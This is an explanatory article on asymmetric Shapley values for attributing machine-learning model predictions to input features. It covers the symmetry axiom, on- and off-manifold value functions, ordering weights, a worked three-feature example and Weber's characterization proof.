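# Asymmetric Shapley values: explaining model predictions by weighting the order of features

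## What is a Shapley value explanation, and what does its symmetry axiom demand?

Asymmetric Shapley values are a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. The method divides a single prediction, such as a neural network's estimate that a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, among the model's input features (age, education, occupation and so on). Each feature receives a number for how far it moved the prediction up or down. The method is a variant of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among people. The ordinary Shapley value starts by treating all features alike, while the asymmetric variant lets an analyst use knowledge of how the features relate, for instance that a person's age comes before their education.

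Ordinary Shapley value explanation is very widely used. In *shapr*, a paper on the software package of that name, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) call it the most prominent framework for explaining complex models. It requires only the ability to run a model on inputs, without access to the model's internals.

### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

In a cooperative game, any group of players is a coalition, and a value function $v$ gives the amount $v(S)$ that each coalition $S$ can earn without the other players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used gloves as an example. Some players own one left glove each, and others own one right glove each. A pair is worth a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. In a small version of this game, Ann has a left glove, and Bob and Cara each have a right glove. Then $v(S)=1$ if $S$ contains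 Ann and at least one of Bob and Cara, and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. The three of them together can earn one dollar, and the problem is how to divide it.

Shapley's solution is to imagine the players entering a room one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. When player $i$ joins the set $S$ of players already there, the player's marginal contribution is the change in the total, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. The Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all the orders. With three players there are six orders, and Ann adds the dollar in four of them because she completes a pair unless she comes first. Bob adds it only in the order Ann, Bob, Cara, and Cara only in the order Ann, Cara, Bob. Ann therefore gets 2/3 of the dollar and the others get 1/6 each.

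For $n$ players the formula is

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many papers print a different-looking version that runs over sets:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q(S)\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],\qquad q(S)=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

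with $N$ for the set of all players and $q(S)$ for the weight of the set $S$. The two agree by a counting argument, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out. The members of $S$ can come first in $|S|!$ arrangements, then $i$ enters, and the remaining players can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ arrangements. The weight $q(S)$ is thus the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$.

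To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in $S$. With no features, $v(\emptyset)$ is the model's average output, and with all of them, $v(N)$ is the prediction $f(x)$. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

### The four axioms

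Why average over orders, when one could divide the total in so many other ways? The usual answer is a list of four conditions.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole amount, $\sum_i\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of value functions is the same weighted sum of the attributions, $\phi_i(\alpha u+\beta v)=\alpha\phi_i(u)+\beta\phi_i(v)$. If a model averages the outputs of several smaller models, its attributions are the averages of theirs.
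- Null player: a player who never changes anything gets nothing. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- Symmetry: players with identical marginal contributions get equal amounts. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.

Shapley proved in 1953 that the average over orders is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, finds this surprising because hardly anything in the axioms suggests marginal contributions. He also ranks the axioms by moral appeal and puts linearity (he uses the slightly weaker "additivity") last, as a mathematical convenience. Shapley originally stated symmetry differently, in a form that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry still uses: if the players are renamed, the payoffs follow the new names and are otherwise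 unchanged. This implies equal payoffs for interchangeable players, since swapping their names leaves $v$ unchanged.

The proof is short, and it isolates the work that symmetry does. For any non-empty set $T$, let $u_T$ be the game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Every value function with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a weighted sum of such games, in exactly one way. In $u_T$, players outside $T$ never change anything, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. Efficiency then leaves the members of $T$ with a total of 1 to share. They are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them $1/|T|$, and linearity carries the result over to every other game. The glove game, for example, is $u_{\{Ann,Bob\}}+u_{\{Ann,Cara\}}-u_{\{Ann,Bob,Cara\}}$, which gives Ann $1/2+1/2-1/3=2/3$, as before. Without symmetry, nothing in this argument settles how the members of $T$ divide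 their 1. (The Shapley value also satisfies a monotonicity axiom, by which no player gets a negative amount if adding players never lowers $v$. With symmetry on the list, one need not assume it separately.)

### What the model outputs when features are missing

The theorem takes $v$ as given. A model, however, normally needs a value for every feature, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the missing ones. The simplest choice is to draw them from the data without regard to the known features:

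$$v_{\text{off}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\right].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known features of the person in question, and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds the remaining features of a randomly drawn person. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, the paper that gave the method its name, point out what can go wrong with census data. The known part may include "never married" as marital status, while the random draw supplies "husband" as the person's relationship within the household. The model then has to score somebody who could not exist. Such inputs lie off the data manifold, the region where real data points are found, so this is the off-manifold value function. The on-manifold value function draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones:

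$$v_{\text{on}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x')\mid x'_S=x_S\right].$$

For someone who never married, "husband" no longer comes up. If all features are independent, the two functions coincide.

Authors name these two functions inconsistently. Jullum and colleagues call them marginal and conditional. Sarpong and Commey call the off-manifold one "interventional", but other authors reserve that word for a third function, in which one sets the known features from outside, as in an experiment, and lets the rest follow causally.

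According to Jullum and colleagues, nearly all popular software computes off-manifold values, largely because they are much easier to compute. There is good evidence that these values can mislead. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built artificial data with 20 features in which outliers differ from normal points in their first five features. They trained detectors that found every outlier, and counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest values. The off-manifold explanations were wrong a quarter of the time when the data had very little noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. The on-manifold error rate was far lower. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a network that predicts income to hide its dependence on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original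 for 98.5% of the data, yet its off-manifold value for sex was zero. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

The on-manifold function can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of five-year mortality on a health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. The on-manifold values still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist circumference. This breaks none of Shapley's axioms. The null-player axiom applies to $v$, not $f$, and under the on-manifold function, learning someone's body mass index does change the expected output. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats this as a serious defect and reports a diabetes model in which seven of ten features had no effect on the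 output but still received credit.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between off-manifold and on-manifold values depends on the purpose, and they tested one case for each. For loan applicants, they changed features to their average values one by one, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. Following the off-manifold ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. For gene data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and here the on-manifold ranking recovered more of the true 40. The loan test somewhat favoured the off-manifold ranking, since the off-manifold function also changes one feature while holding its correlates fixed. Still, it is reasonable to use off-manifold values to describe the formula inside the model and on-manifold values to describe the information that each feature carries about the output.

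### From one prediction to the whole model

The attributions so far are local, meaning that each set explains a single prediction. A global attribution is the average of the local ones over the data. For a classifier, the local attributions explain the probability the model gives to each data point's true class. Because of efficiency, the global values add up to the model's accuracy minus the accuracy it would have with no features, so each can be read as a feature's share of the accuracy. Accuracy here means the success rate from picking each label at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than always picking the most likely class.

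This reading can fail when Shapley values are computed off the manifold. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues trained a network to tell older abalone (a shellfish) from younger ones using their weights and lengths, which are tightly correlated. One feature received a large negative off-manifold value, as though the model would be more accurate without it.

### Should redundant features share the credit equally?

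Symmetry seems harmless in the glove game because Bob and Cara own identical gloves, and paying Bob more would require a reason from outside the game. When the players are features, there is often an outside reason to credit one more than another.

Suppose a gene variant always causes an enzyme deficiency and is its only cause. Half of all patients have both, and a model outputs 1 for patients with the deficiency and 0 otherwise. For a patient who has both, $v(\emptyset)=1/2$. On the manifold, either feature alone determines the output, so $v(\{variant\})=v(\{deficiency\})=v(N)=1$. Whichever feature enters first gets 1/2 and the other gets 0, so each receives 1/4 when averaged over the two orders. Yet a doctor who knows the biology might prefer to give the variant the full 1/2, since the deficiency only passes on the variant's effect.

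Frye, Rowat and Feige make this argument in general form. Under the on-manifold function, the condition in the symmetry axiom holds when two features carry identical information about the model's output, whatever else is known. Unless the features are irrelevant to the output, this typically happens when each determines the other. The axiom then requires that they get equal credit, even if one is known to cause the other. Frye, Rowat and Feige add that an analyst may want a sparser explanation that gives the credit to one feature. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) raises the same complaint about features that depend deterministically on one another.

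The symmetry axiom matters even though exact redundancy is rare in real data, because it singles out the equal average over orders, which also applies to features that only partly overlap. In the census data, marital status and household relationship correlate so closely that Frye, Rowat and Feige found equal on-manifold values for them, though neither feature duplicates the other.

Switching to the off-manifold function does not solve the problem. In the gene example, it gives the deficiency 1/2 and the variant 0 because the model uses only the deficiency column. A model trained on the other column would make the same predictions for every real patient but get the opposite explanation. Neither result depends on which feature caused the other.

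The case for symmetry is that the on-manifold $v$ depends only on the model and on how the features occur together in the data. Which of two redundant features causes the other makes no difference to any $v(S)$. If a rule uses only $v$, there are therefore no grounds for favouring one of them, and an unequal split would have to come from something like the order of the columns in a spreadsheet. Serrano treats the axiom as a matter of fairness, with equal treatment for players who are substitutes. Even Frye, Rowat and Feige call symmetry a reasonable initial expectation, and say that the Shapley value makes the least use of knowledge about the data.

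Sharing credit can also be useful in practice. A biologist choosing genes for further tests usually doesn't know which of several correlated genes matters, and Chen and colleagues argue that the biologist should want the credit spread among them. (Their gene experiment compared value functions, so it does not test symmetry itself.) I think the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

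## How do weights on feature orderings define an attribution?

In the gene example, a doctor can give the variant the full 1/2 by counting only the order in which it enters first. If the doctor instead puts a weight of 3/4 on this order and 1/4 on the other, the variant gets 3/8 and the deficiency gets 1/8.

Asymmetric Shapley values extend this idea to any number of features. An analyst chooses ordering weights $w$, which are a probability distribution over all $n!$ orders, so no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The asymmetric Shapley value of feature $i$ is its expected marginal contribution when the order comes from this distribution:

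$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is again the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. If every order has weight $1/n!$, this is the ordinary Shapley value.

The weights are chosen separately from the value function $v$. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) stress in *Beyond Shapley Values* that no way of averaging can repair a badly chosen $v$, and they consider the choice of $v$ more important than the choice of weights. Frye, Rowat and Feige pair the weights with the on-manifold value function, as does *Beyond Shapley Values*.

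The 2019 preprint by Frye, Rowat and Feige appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Their formula comes from game theory, where it is called the random-order value. It belongs to a wider family of "probabilistic values", which assign each player an expected marginal contribution and go back at least to a discussion paper by Dubey and Weber (1977), *Probabilistic Values for Games*. In a later chapter with the same title, Weber (1988) proved that the random-order values, also known as quasivalues, are exactly the efficient members of this family. Game theorists had their own reasons for giving up symmetry. Kubena and Franek (2012), in *Symmetries of Quasi-Values*, point out that friendships and other links between players can make equal treatment unrealistic.

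The definition allows any weights, but in machine learning "asymmetric Shapley values" often refers to the case of equal weights on all the orders that put causes before their effects. *Beyond Shapley* starts from the general definition and then studies only this case.

### What remains without symmetry

Efficiency does not depend on treating the orders equally, because it already holds in each order separately. Suppose that three features enter in the order 2, 3, 1. Their marginal contributions add up to

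$$[v(\{2\})-v(\emptyset)]+[v(\{2,3\})-v(\{2\})]+[v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{2,3\})].$$

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except $v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\emptyset)$. The same happens in any order and with any number of features. Since the attributions add up to the same total in every order, their weighted averages across orders do too.

Linearity holds for a similar reason. In a fixed order, the marginal contribution under $\alpha u+\beta v$ is $\alpha$ times the contribution under $u$ plus $\beta$ times the contribution under $v$, and averaging preserves this. This requires the same weights for both value functions. If an analyst instead chose, for each model, the order that gave the shortest explanation, the attributions would still add up to the right total, but linearity would generally fail.

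The null-player axiom holds because a feature that never changes $v$ has only zero marginal contributions, and their average is zero. Monotonicity holds because if adding features never lowers $v$, no marginal contribution is negative, so no average of them is either. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) lists all four properties for random-order values when some players must come before others.

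### Three features and six orders

A small model shows how much the weights can matter. It has three features, each equal to 0 or 1. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent fair coins, and $X_2$ equals $X_1$ with probability 0.9. The model outputs $x_2x_3$, which is 1 for the input being explained, $(1,1,1)$. In a looser version of the gene example, $X_1$ could be a gene variant, $X_2$ a deficiency that usually accompanies it, and $X_3$ exposure to a drug, so the model outputs 1 for people with both the deficiency and the exposure.

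When no feature values are known, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both 1 with probability 1/4, so the on-manifold value function gives $v(\emptyset)=0.25$. Given only that $X_1=1$, $X_2$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and $X_3$ is 1 with probability 0.5, so $v(\{1\})=0.45$. The other values follow in the same way.

| Known features | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
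| $v$ | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The attributions must therefore add up to $1-0.25=0.75$. The next table gives the marginal contributions in each order.

| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
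| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the third row, for example, adding $X_3$ raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.50, then $X_1$ raises it to 0.90 and $X_2$ to 1.

Equal weights on all six orders give the Shapley values, $(0.133, 0.208, 0.408)$. Each value is how much learning that feature changes the expected output, on average, if we learn the features in a random order. $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry much of the same information, and the Shapley values divide the credit for it between them.

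Suppose instead that only the first three rows count, with weight 1/3 each. In these rows $X_1$ comes before $X_2$, and the result is $(0.267, 0.083, 0.400)$. $X_1$ now gets credit for everything it reveals about $X_2$, and $X_2$ gets only what it adds after that. A doctor would be asking how much we learn from the genetic test, and how much more we learn by then testing for the deficiency itself. The values $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{2,3\})$ don't affect the result, since in these rows we never know $X_2$ without also knowing $X_1$.

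Equal weights on the last three rows, where $X_2$ comes before $X_1$, give $(0, 0.333, 0.417)$. Once we know about the deficiency, the genetic test adds nothing, because the model's output depends only on $X_2$ and $X_3$. If the variant causes the deficiency, Frye, Rowat and Feige would call these weights proximate and the previous ones distal.

All three answers are correct for the same model and the same person, but they depend on the on-manifold function. With an off-manifold function, $X_1$ gets 0 under all ordering weights, because the model never uses it.

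### From equal weights to a single order

Uniform weights are one end of a range. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe them as the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that they favour no order over any other. At the other end, a single order has all the weight, and the attribution is one row of the table. This can make sense when the features have a natural sequence, such as readings taken over time.

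Every other choice of weights gives a weighted average of the rows, so each feature's attribution must lie between the smallest and largest values in its column. These ranges are 0 to 0.40 for $X_1$, 0.05 to 0.50 for $X_2$, and 0.25 to 0.50 for $X_3$. The weights can also change the ranking of the features. $X_1$ is the least important feature under uniform weights but the most important when all the weight is on the order 3, 1, 2.

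Different weights do not always give different attributions. To compute the attribution of feature $i$, we only need to know how likely each set of features is to be the set that precedes it. If we write $q_i(S)$ for the total weight of the orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, then

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q_i(S)\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses this sum to show that every random-order value is a probabilistic value. Two sets of weights that agree on every $q_i(S)$ give the same attributions for every model. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but a formula by Kubena and Franek implies that the resulting attribution rules have only 4,097 independent parameters.

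With four or more features, non-uniform weights can give the Shapley value for every value function, as Kubena and Franek showed. An order is "even" if an even number of swaps turns the order $1,2,\dots,n$ into it. Half of all orders are even, and with four or more features, equal weights on the even orders alone give the Shapley value. Il Idrissi and colleagues later made the common claim that a random-order value equals the Shapley value only if the weights are uniform. If the weights have to work for every value function, this is true only with up to three features.

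This holds because any feature $i$ has at least three others around it, so at least two of them are on the same side of it. Swapping those two turns an even order into an odd one without changing which features precede $i$. Each possible set of predecessors therefore occurs in as many even orders as odd ones, and dropping the odd orders changes none of the $q_i(S)$. With three features, the argument fails when $i$ is in the middle, with one feature on each side. In the example, the even orders are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, and equal weights on them give $(0.200, 0.133, 0.417)$, which is not the Shapley value.

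### Who comes last?

A second way to read the formula explains why a feature gains or loses from its place in the order. It uses the simple games $u_T$ from the proof that the Shapley value is unique. The amount of $u_T$ in $v$ is the dividend of $T$, written $d(T)$ here. According to Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, the economist John Harsanyi introduced the concept in 1959. The dividend is the part of $v$ that belongs to the members of $T$ jointly and to no smaller group among them. The dividends of all the sets inside $S$ add up to $v(S)$, and one can compute them from $v$ by alternately adding and subtracting:

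$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}d(T),\qquad d(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

For a single feature, the dividend is $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$. For a pair, it is $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset)$, which is the effect of the two together minus the sum of their separate effects. The empty set's dividend, $v(\emptyset)$, is not assigned to any feature.

When feature $i$ joins the features already present, $v$ changes by the dividends of the sets that $i$ completes. A set is complete once its last member has arrived. So in any single order, the whole dividend of $T$ goes to whichever member of $T$ comes last. Averaging over the orders gives

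$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}d(T)\cdot\Pr\nolimits_w(i\text{ comes last among the members of }T).$$

Dehez credits the single-order result to Derks, Haller and Peters (2000). Under uniform weights, each member of $T$ is last with probability $1/|T|$, which gives the equal split that the symmetry axiom requires. Without that axiom, the proof leaves the split open, and the ordering weights determine it.

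The three-feature example has seven dividends to distribute.

| Set | Dividend | Split under uniform weights | Split with $X_1$ before $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | all to $X_1$ | all to $X_1$ |
| 2 | 0.25 | all to $X_2$ | all to $X_2$ |
| 3 | 0.25 | all to $X_3$ | all to $X_3$ |
| 1, 2 | −0.20 | 1/2 each | all to $X_2$ |
| 1, 3 | 0.20 | 1/2 each | 1/3 to $X_1$, 2/3 to $X_3$ |
| 2, 3 | 0.25 | 1/2 each | 2/3 to $X_2$, 1/3 to $X_3$ |
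| 1, 2, 3 | −0.20 | 1/3 each | 2/3 to $X_2$, 1/3 to $X_3$ |

With $X_1$ before $X_2$, for instance, $X_2$ gets $0.25-0.20+\tfrac{2}{3}(0.25)-\tfrac{2}{3}(0.20)=0.083$, as before.

$X_1$ and $X_2$ have a negative dividend because their effects overlap. $X_1$ alone raises the expected output by 0.20 and $X_2$ alone raises it by 0.25, but together they raise it by only 0.25, since $X_1$ adds nothing to $X_2$. Summing the separate effects counts 0.20 twice, so 0.20 is subtracted from whichever feature comes last. $X_2$ and $X_3$ have a positive dividend because the model outputs 1 only when both are 1, and this dividend is added to whichever of the two comes last.

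An early place in the order therefore gives more credit to a feature that overlaps with others and less to one that needs others to have its effect. An analyst who puts a cause first to give it more credit may end up giving it less. For example, $X_3$, which overlaps with no other feature, gets 0.25 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes last. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes the whole method as a way to assign interactions unequally where the Shapley value splits them equally.

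Putting $X_1$ before $X_2$ also lowers the attribution of $X_3$ slightly, from 0.408 to 0.400, although the rule doesn't involve $X_3$. The rule raises the probability that $X_2$ comes after $X_3$ from 1/2 to 2/3, so $X_2$ gets more of the dividend that it shares with $X_3$. A larger part of the dividend that $X_3$ shares with $X_1$ offsets most of this loss.

Kubena and Franek describe rules that skip the orders and give each dividend directly to one freely chosen member of its set. These rules satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, but many of them match no ordering weights. A feature that comes last in a large set also comes last in every smaller set that contains it, so its share of a dividend can't grow as the set gets larger. Suppose a rule gives $X_1$ the dividends of $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ but gives $X_3$ the dividend of $\{1,3\}$. No order is compatible with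 this, because if $X_1$ comes last of all three, it also comes after $X_3$. In the example, $X_1$ would get $0.20-0.20-0.20=-0.20$, even though learning $X_1$ never lowers the expected output. The rule therefore breaks the monotonicity axiom, which every random-order value satisfies.

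## Which axioms leave exactly these attributions?

Every random-order value satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and monotonicity. Weber's 1988 chapter, which examines how far each of Shapley's axioms narrows the choice of rule, proves the converse. Any rule that satisfies these four axioms is an average over orders with some fixed ordering weights, so the axioms leave exactly the family of asymmetric Shapley values. Shapley's theorem uses symmetry instead of monotonicity, and only the Shapley value satisfies its axioms.

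In this theorem, a rule is a method that gives attributions for every possible value function on a fixed set of features. The proof introduces the axioms one at a time. Most steps apply the rule to a value function so simple that the axiom determines the attributions.

### Where the marginal contributions come from

For any set $S$, consider the value function that equals 1 for $S$ and 0 for every other set. Every $v$ is a weighted sum of such functions, with the numbers $v(S)$ as the weights. If the rule gives feature $i$ the amount $a_i(S)$ in this function, linearity implies

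$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}a_i(S)\,v(S).$$

A linear rule is therefore a list of coefficients. In a model with three features, each feature has eight coefficients, one for every set of features.

The null-player axiom ties these coefficients together in pairs. Take a set $S$ that does not contain $i$, and let $v$ equal 1 for $S$ and $S\cup\{i\}$ and 0 for all other sets. Feature $i$ never changes this $v$, so it must get zero, which means that $a_i(S)+a_i(S\cup\{i\})=0$. If we write $p_i(S)$ for $a_i(S\cup\{i\})$, the formula becomes

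$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_i(S)\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

Each attribution is now a weighted sum of marginal contributions. Serrano found it surprising that Shapley's axioms lead to marginal contributions at all. They do because a linear rule that gives null players nothing must be built from the differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$.

The test function in this step falls back to 0 when features other than $i$ join. *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) avoids this by using two functions that never decrease as features join. One equals 1 for every set that contains $S$. The other is the same except that it equals 0 for $S$ and $S\cup\{i\}$. Feature $i$ is a null player in both, and their difference is the test function above. The argument therefore also works if we consider only games in which adding players never lowers the value.

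So far the coefficients can be any numbers, including negative ones. In the three-feature example, $X_1$ has four of them, one each for joining the empty set, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$.

### Monotonicity rules out negative coefficients

The monotonicity axiom forbids negative attributions when adding a feature never lowers $v$. To apply it to a single coefficient $p_i(S)$, let $v$ equal 1 for every set that contains $S$ and at least one more feature, and 0 for all other sets.

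Feature $i$ changes this $v$ only when it joins $S$ itself, which raises $v$ from 0 to 1. When $i$ joins a larger set that contains $S$, $v$ is already 1, and when $i$ joins a set that lacks some member of $S$, $v$ stays at 0. The rule therefore gives feature $i$ exactly $p_i(S)$. Since $v$ never falls, the axiom requires $p_i(S)\ge 0$.

For instance, if $S=\{3\}$, then $v$ equals 1 for $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$. $X_1$ changes $v$ only when it joins $\{3\}$, so its attribution is $p_1(\{3\})$.

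Real explanations rarely involve functions like this, because learning a feature often lowers a model's expected output. But a linear rule uses the same coefficients for every $v$, so any constraints the axiom places on them through the test function apply to all other functions too. Models can also produce the test functions. In the three-feature example, all eight combinations of feature values can occur, so we can find a model with any on-manifold value function we like, provided that its outputs can be any numbers.

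### Efficiency turns the coefficients into a flow

Efficiency links the coefficients of different features. When we add up the attributions of all features, $v(T)$ appears once with a plus sign for each feature in $T$, as the result of that feature's arrival. It also appears once with a minus sign for each feature outside $T$, as the starting point for that feature's arrival. The total has to equal $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ for every $v$, so everything else must cancel. For every set $T$ other than $\emptyset$ and $N$, this means

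$$\sum_{i\in T}p_i(T\setminus\{i\})=\sum_{i\notin T}p_i(T).$$

For the two remaining sets, it means $\sum_i p_i(\emptyset)=1$ and $\sum_i p_i(N\setminus\{i\})=1$.

We can picture the coefficients $p_i(S)$ as water flowing through a network of pipes. Each set of features is a junction, and a pipe runs from $S$ to $S\cup\{i\}$ for every feature $i$ outside $S$. That pipe carries $p_i(S)$ units of water. One unit enters at the empty set and leaves at the full set. At every junction in between, as much water flows out as flows in.

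Dehez gives the same conditions for players who leave a coalition instead of joining one. *Shapley-like values without symmetry* writes the rule as a matrix with a row for each player and a column for each set. Efficiency then requires each column to sum to −1 for the empty set, 1 for the full set, and 0 for any other set.

Here is the flow for the three-feature example, with equal weights on the three orders that put $X_1$ before $X_2$.

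| From | To | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2/3 |
| none | 3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |

For example, the set $\{1,3\}$ receives 1/3 from $\{1\}$ and 1/3 from $\{3\}$, and passes on 2/3. The other five pipes are empty because they would require $X_2$ to come before $X_1$.

The flow picture also explains why attribution rules for ten features have only 4,097 independent parameters. The network has $10\times 2^9=5{,}120$ pipes and $2^{10}=1{,}024$ junctions. Each junction imposes one condition, but one of these follows from the rest, so only 1,023 are independent. That leaves $5{,}120-1{,}023=4{,}097$ parameters.

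Efficiency also makes the coefficients of each feature $i$ add up to 1. To see this, let $v$ equal 1 for every set that contains $i$ and 0 for the rest. All other features are null players, so $i$ must get an attribution of 1. Its marginal contribution to every set is also 1, so its attribution is the sum of its coefficients, which must therefore be 1. Since none of the coefficients is negative, each attribution is a weighted average of the feature's marginal contributions and lies between the smallest and largest of them. *Shapley-like values without symmetry* takes this last property, "reasonableness", as an axiom in place of both monotonicity and the null-player axiom.

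### From the flow back to the orders

We still have to show that every such flow comes from ordering weights. To build a random order, we start at the empty set and add one feature at a time until we reach the full set. Let $F(S)=\sum_{i\notin S}p_i(S)$ be the total flow out of $S$. From $S$, we add feature $i$ with probability $p_i(S)/F(S)$.

This random walk passes through each set $S$ with probability $F(S)$. It certainly passes through the empty set, where $F(\emptyset)=1$. If the claim holds for all sets of a given size, then the walk takes the step from $S$ to $S\cup\{i\}$ with probability

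$$F(S)\times\frac{p_i(S)}{F(S)}=p_i(S).$$

Adding up all the ways into a set $T$ of the next size gives the total flow into $T$. This equals the flow out of $T$, so the claim holds for $T$ as well. (If no water reaches a set, the walk never gets there, and we need no probabilities for it.)

Every walk from the empty set to the full set is an order of the features, so the walk defines ordering weights:

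$$w(\pi)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{\pi_k}(S_{k-1})}{F(S_{k-1})},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th feature in the order and $S_{k-1}$ is the set of features before it. Under these weights, feature $i$ arrives just after exactly the members of $S$ with probability $p_i(S)$. The rule therefore gives each feature its expected marginal contribution in a random order, which completes the proof.

In the example, the walk adds $X_1$ first with probability 2/3 and $X_3$ first with probability 1/3. After $X_1$, it adds $X_2$ or $X_3$ with probability 1/2 each, so the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 each get weight 1/3. After $X_3$, it has to add $X_1$ before $X_2$, so the order 3, 1, 2 also gets weight 1/3. These are the weights we started from.

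We don't always get back the same weights, because each step of the walk depends on which features are already present but not on the order in which they arrived. For example, if we start with equal weights on the even orders of four features, the walk gives equal weights on all 24 orders.

*Shapley-like values without symmetry* gives another proof by treating the set of permitted rules as a geometric solid and showing that its corners are the $n!$ single orders, so every other rule is a weighted average of the corners. Derks (2005) gives a different proof in *A new proof for Weber's characterization of the random order values* (*Mathematical Social Sciences*).

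*Value theory without symmetry* (Haimanko, 2000) extends the result beyond Weber's finite universe of players. It also studies a more specific way to produce random orders, in which each player arrives at an independent random time between 0 and 1. This method can't produce all ordering weights. For example, it can't give weight 1/2 to the order 1, 2, 3 and 1/2 to the order 3, 2, 1, because player 2 would always have to arrive between the other two, and that would require their arrival times to depend on each other.

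### Three axioms are not enough

Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, but other rules do too, although Frye and colleagues write that asymmetric Shapley values "uniquely satisfy" these axioms. Without monotonicity, the weights on the orderings only have to add up to 1, so some can be negative.

Suppose a model has two features, and $v$ equals 1 when we know both and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature enters last gets the 1. If the order 1, 2 has a weight of 2 and the order 2, 1 has a weight of −1, feature 1 gets $2\times 0-1\times 1=-1$ and feature 2 gets $2\times 1-1\times 0=2$. The attributions add up to 1, as efficiency requires, and linearity and the null-player axiom also hold. But feature 1 gets a negative attribution even though it never lowers $v$.

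Larger weights make this worse. If the order 1, 2 has weight 101 and the order 2, 1 has weight −100, the attributions are −100 and 101. In the three-feature example, a weight of 2 on the order 3, 1, 2 and −1 on the order 2, 1, 3 gives $(0.80,-0.05,0)$. $X_3$ gets an attribution of 0, even though it raises the expected output by at least 0.25 in every order.

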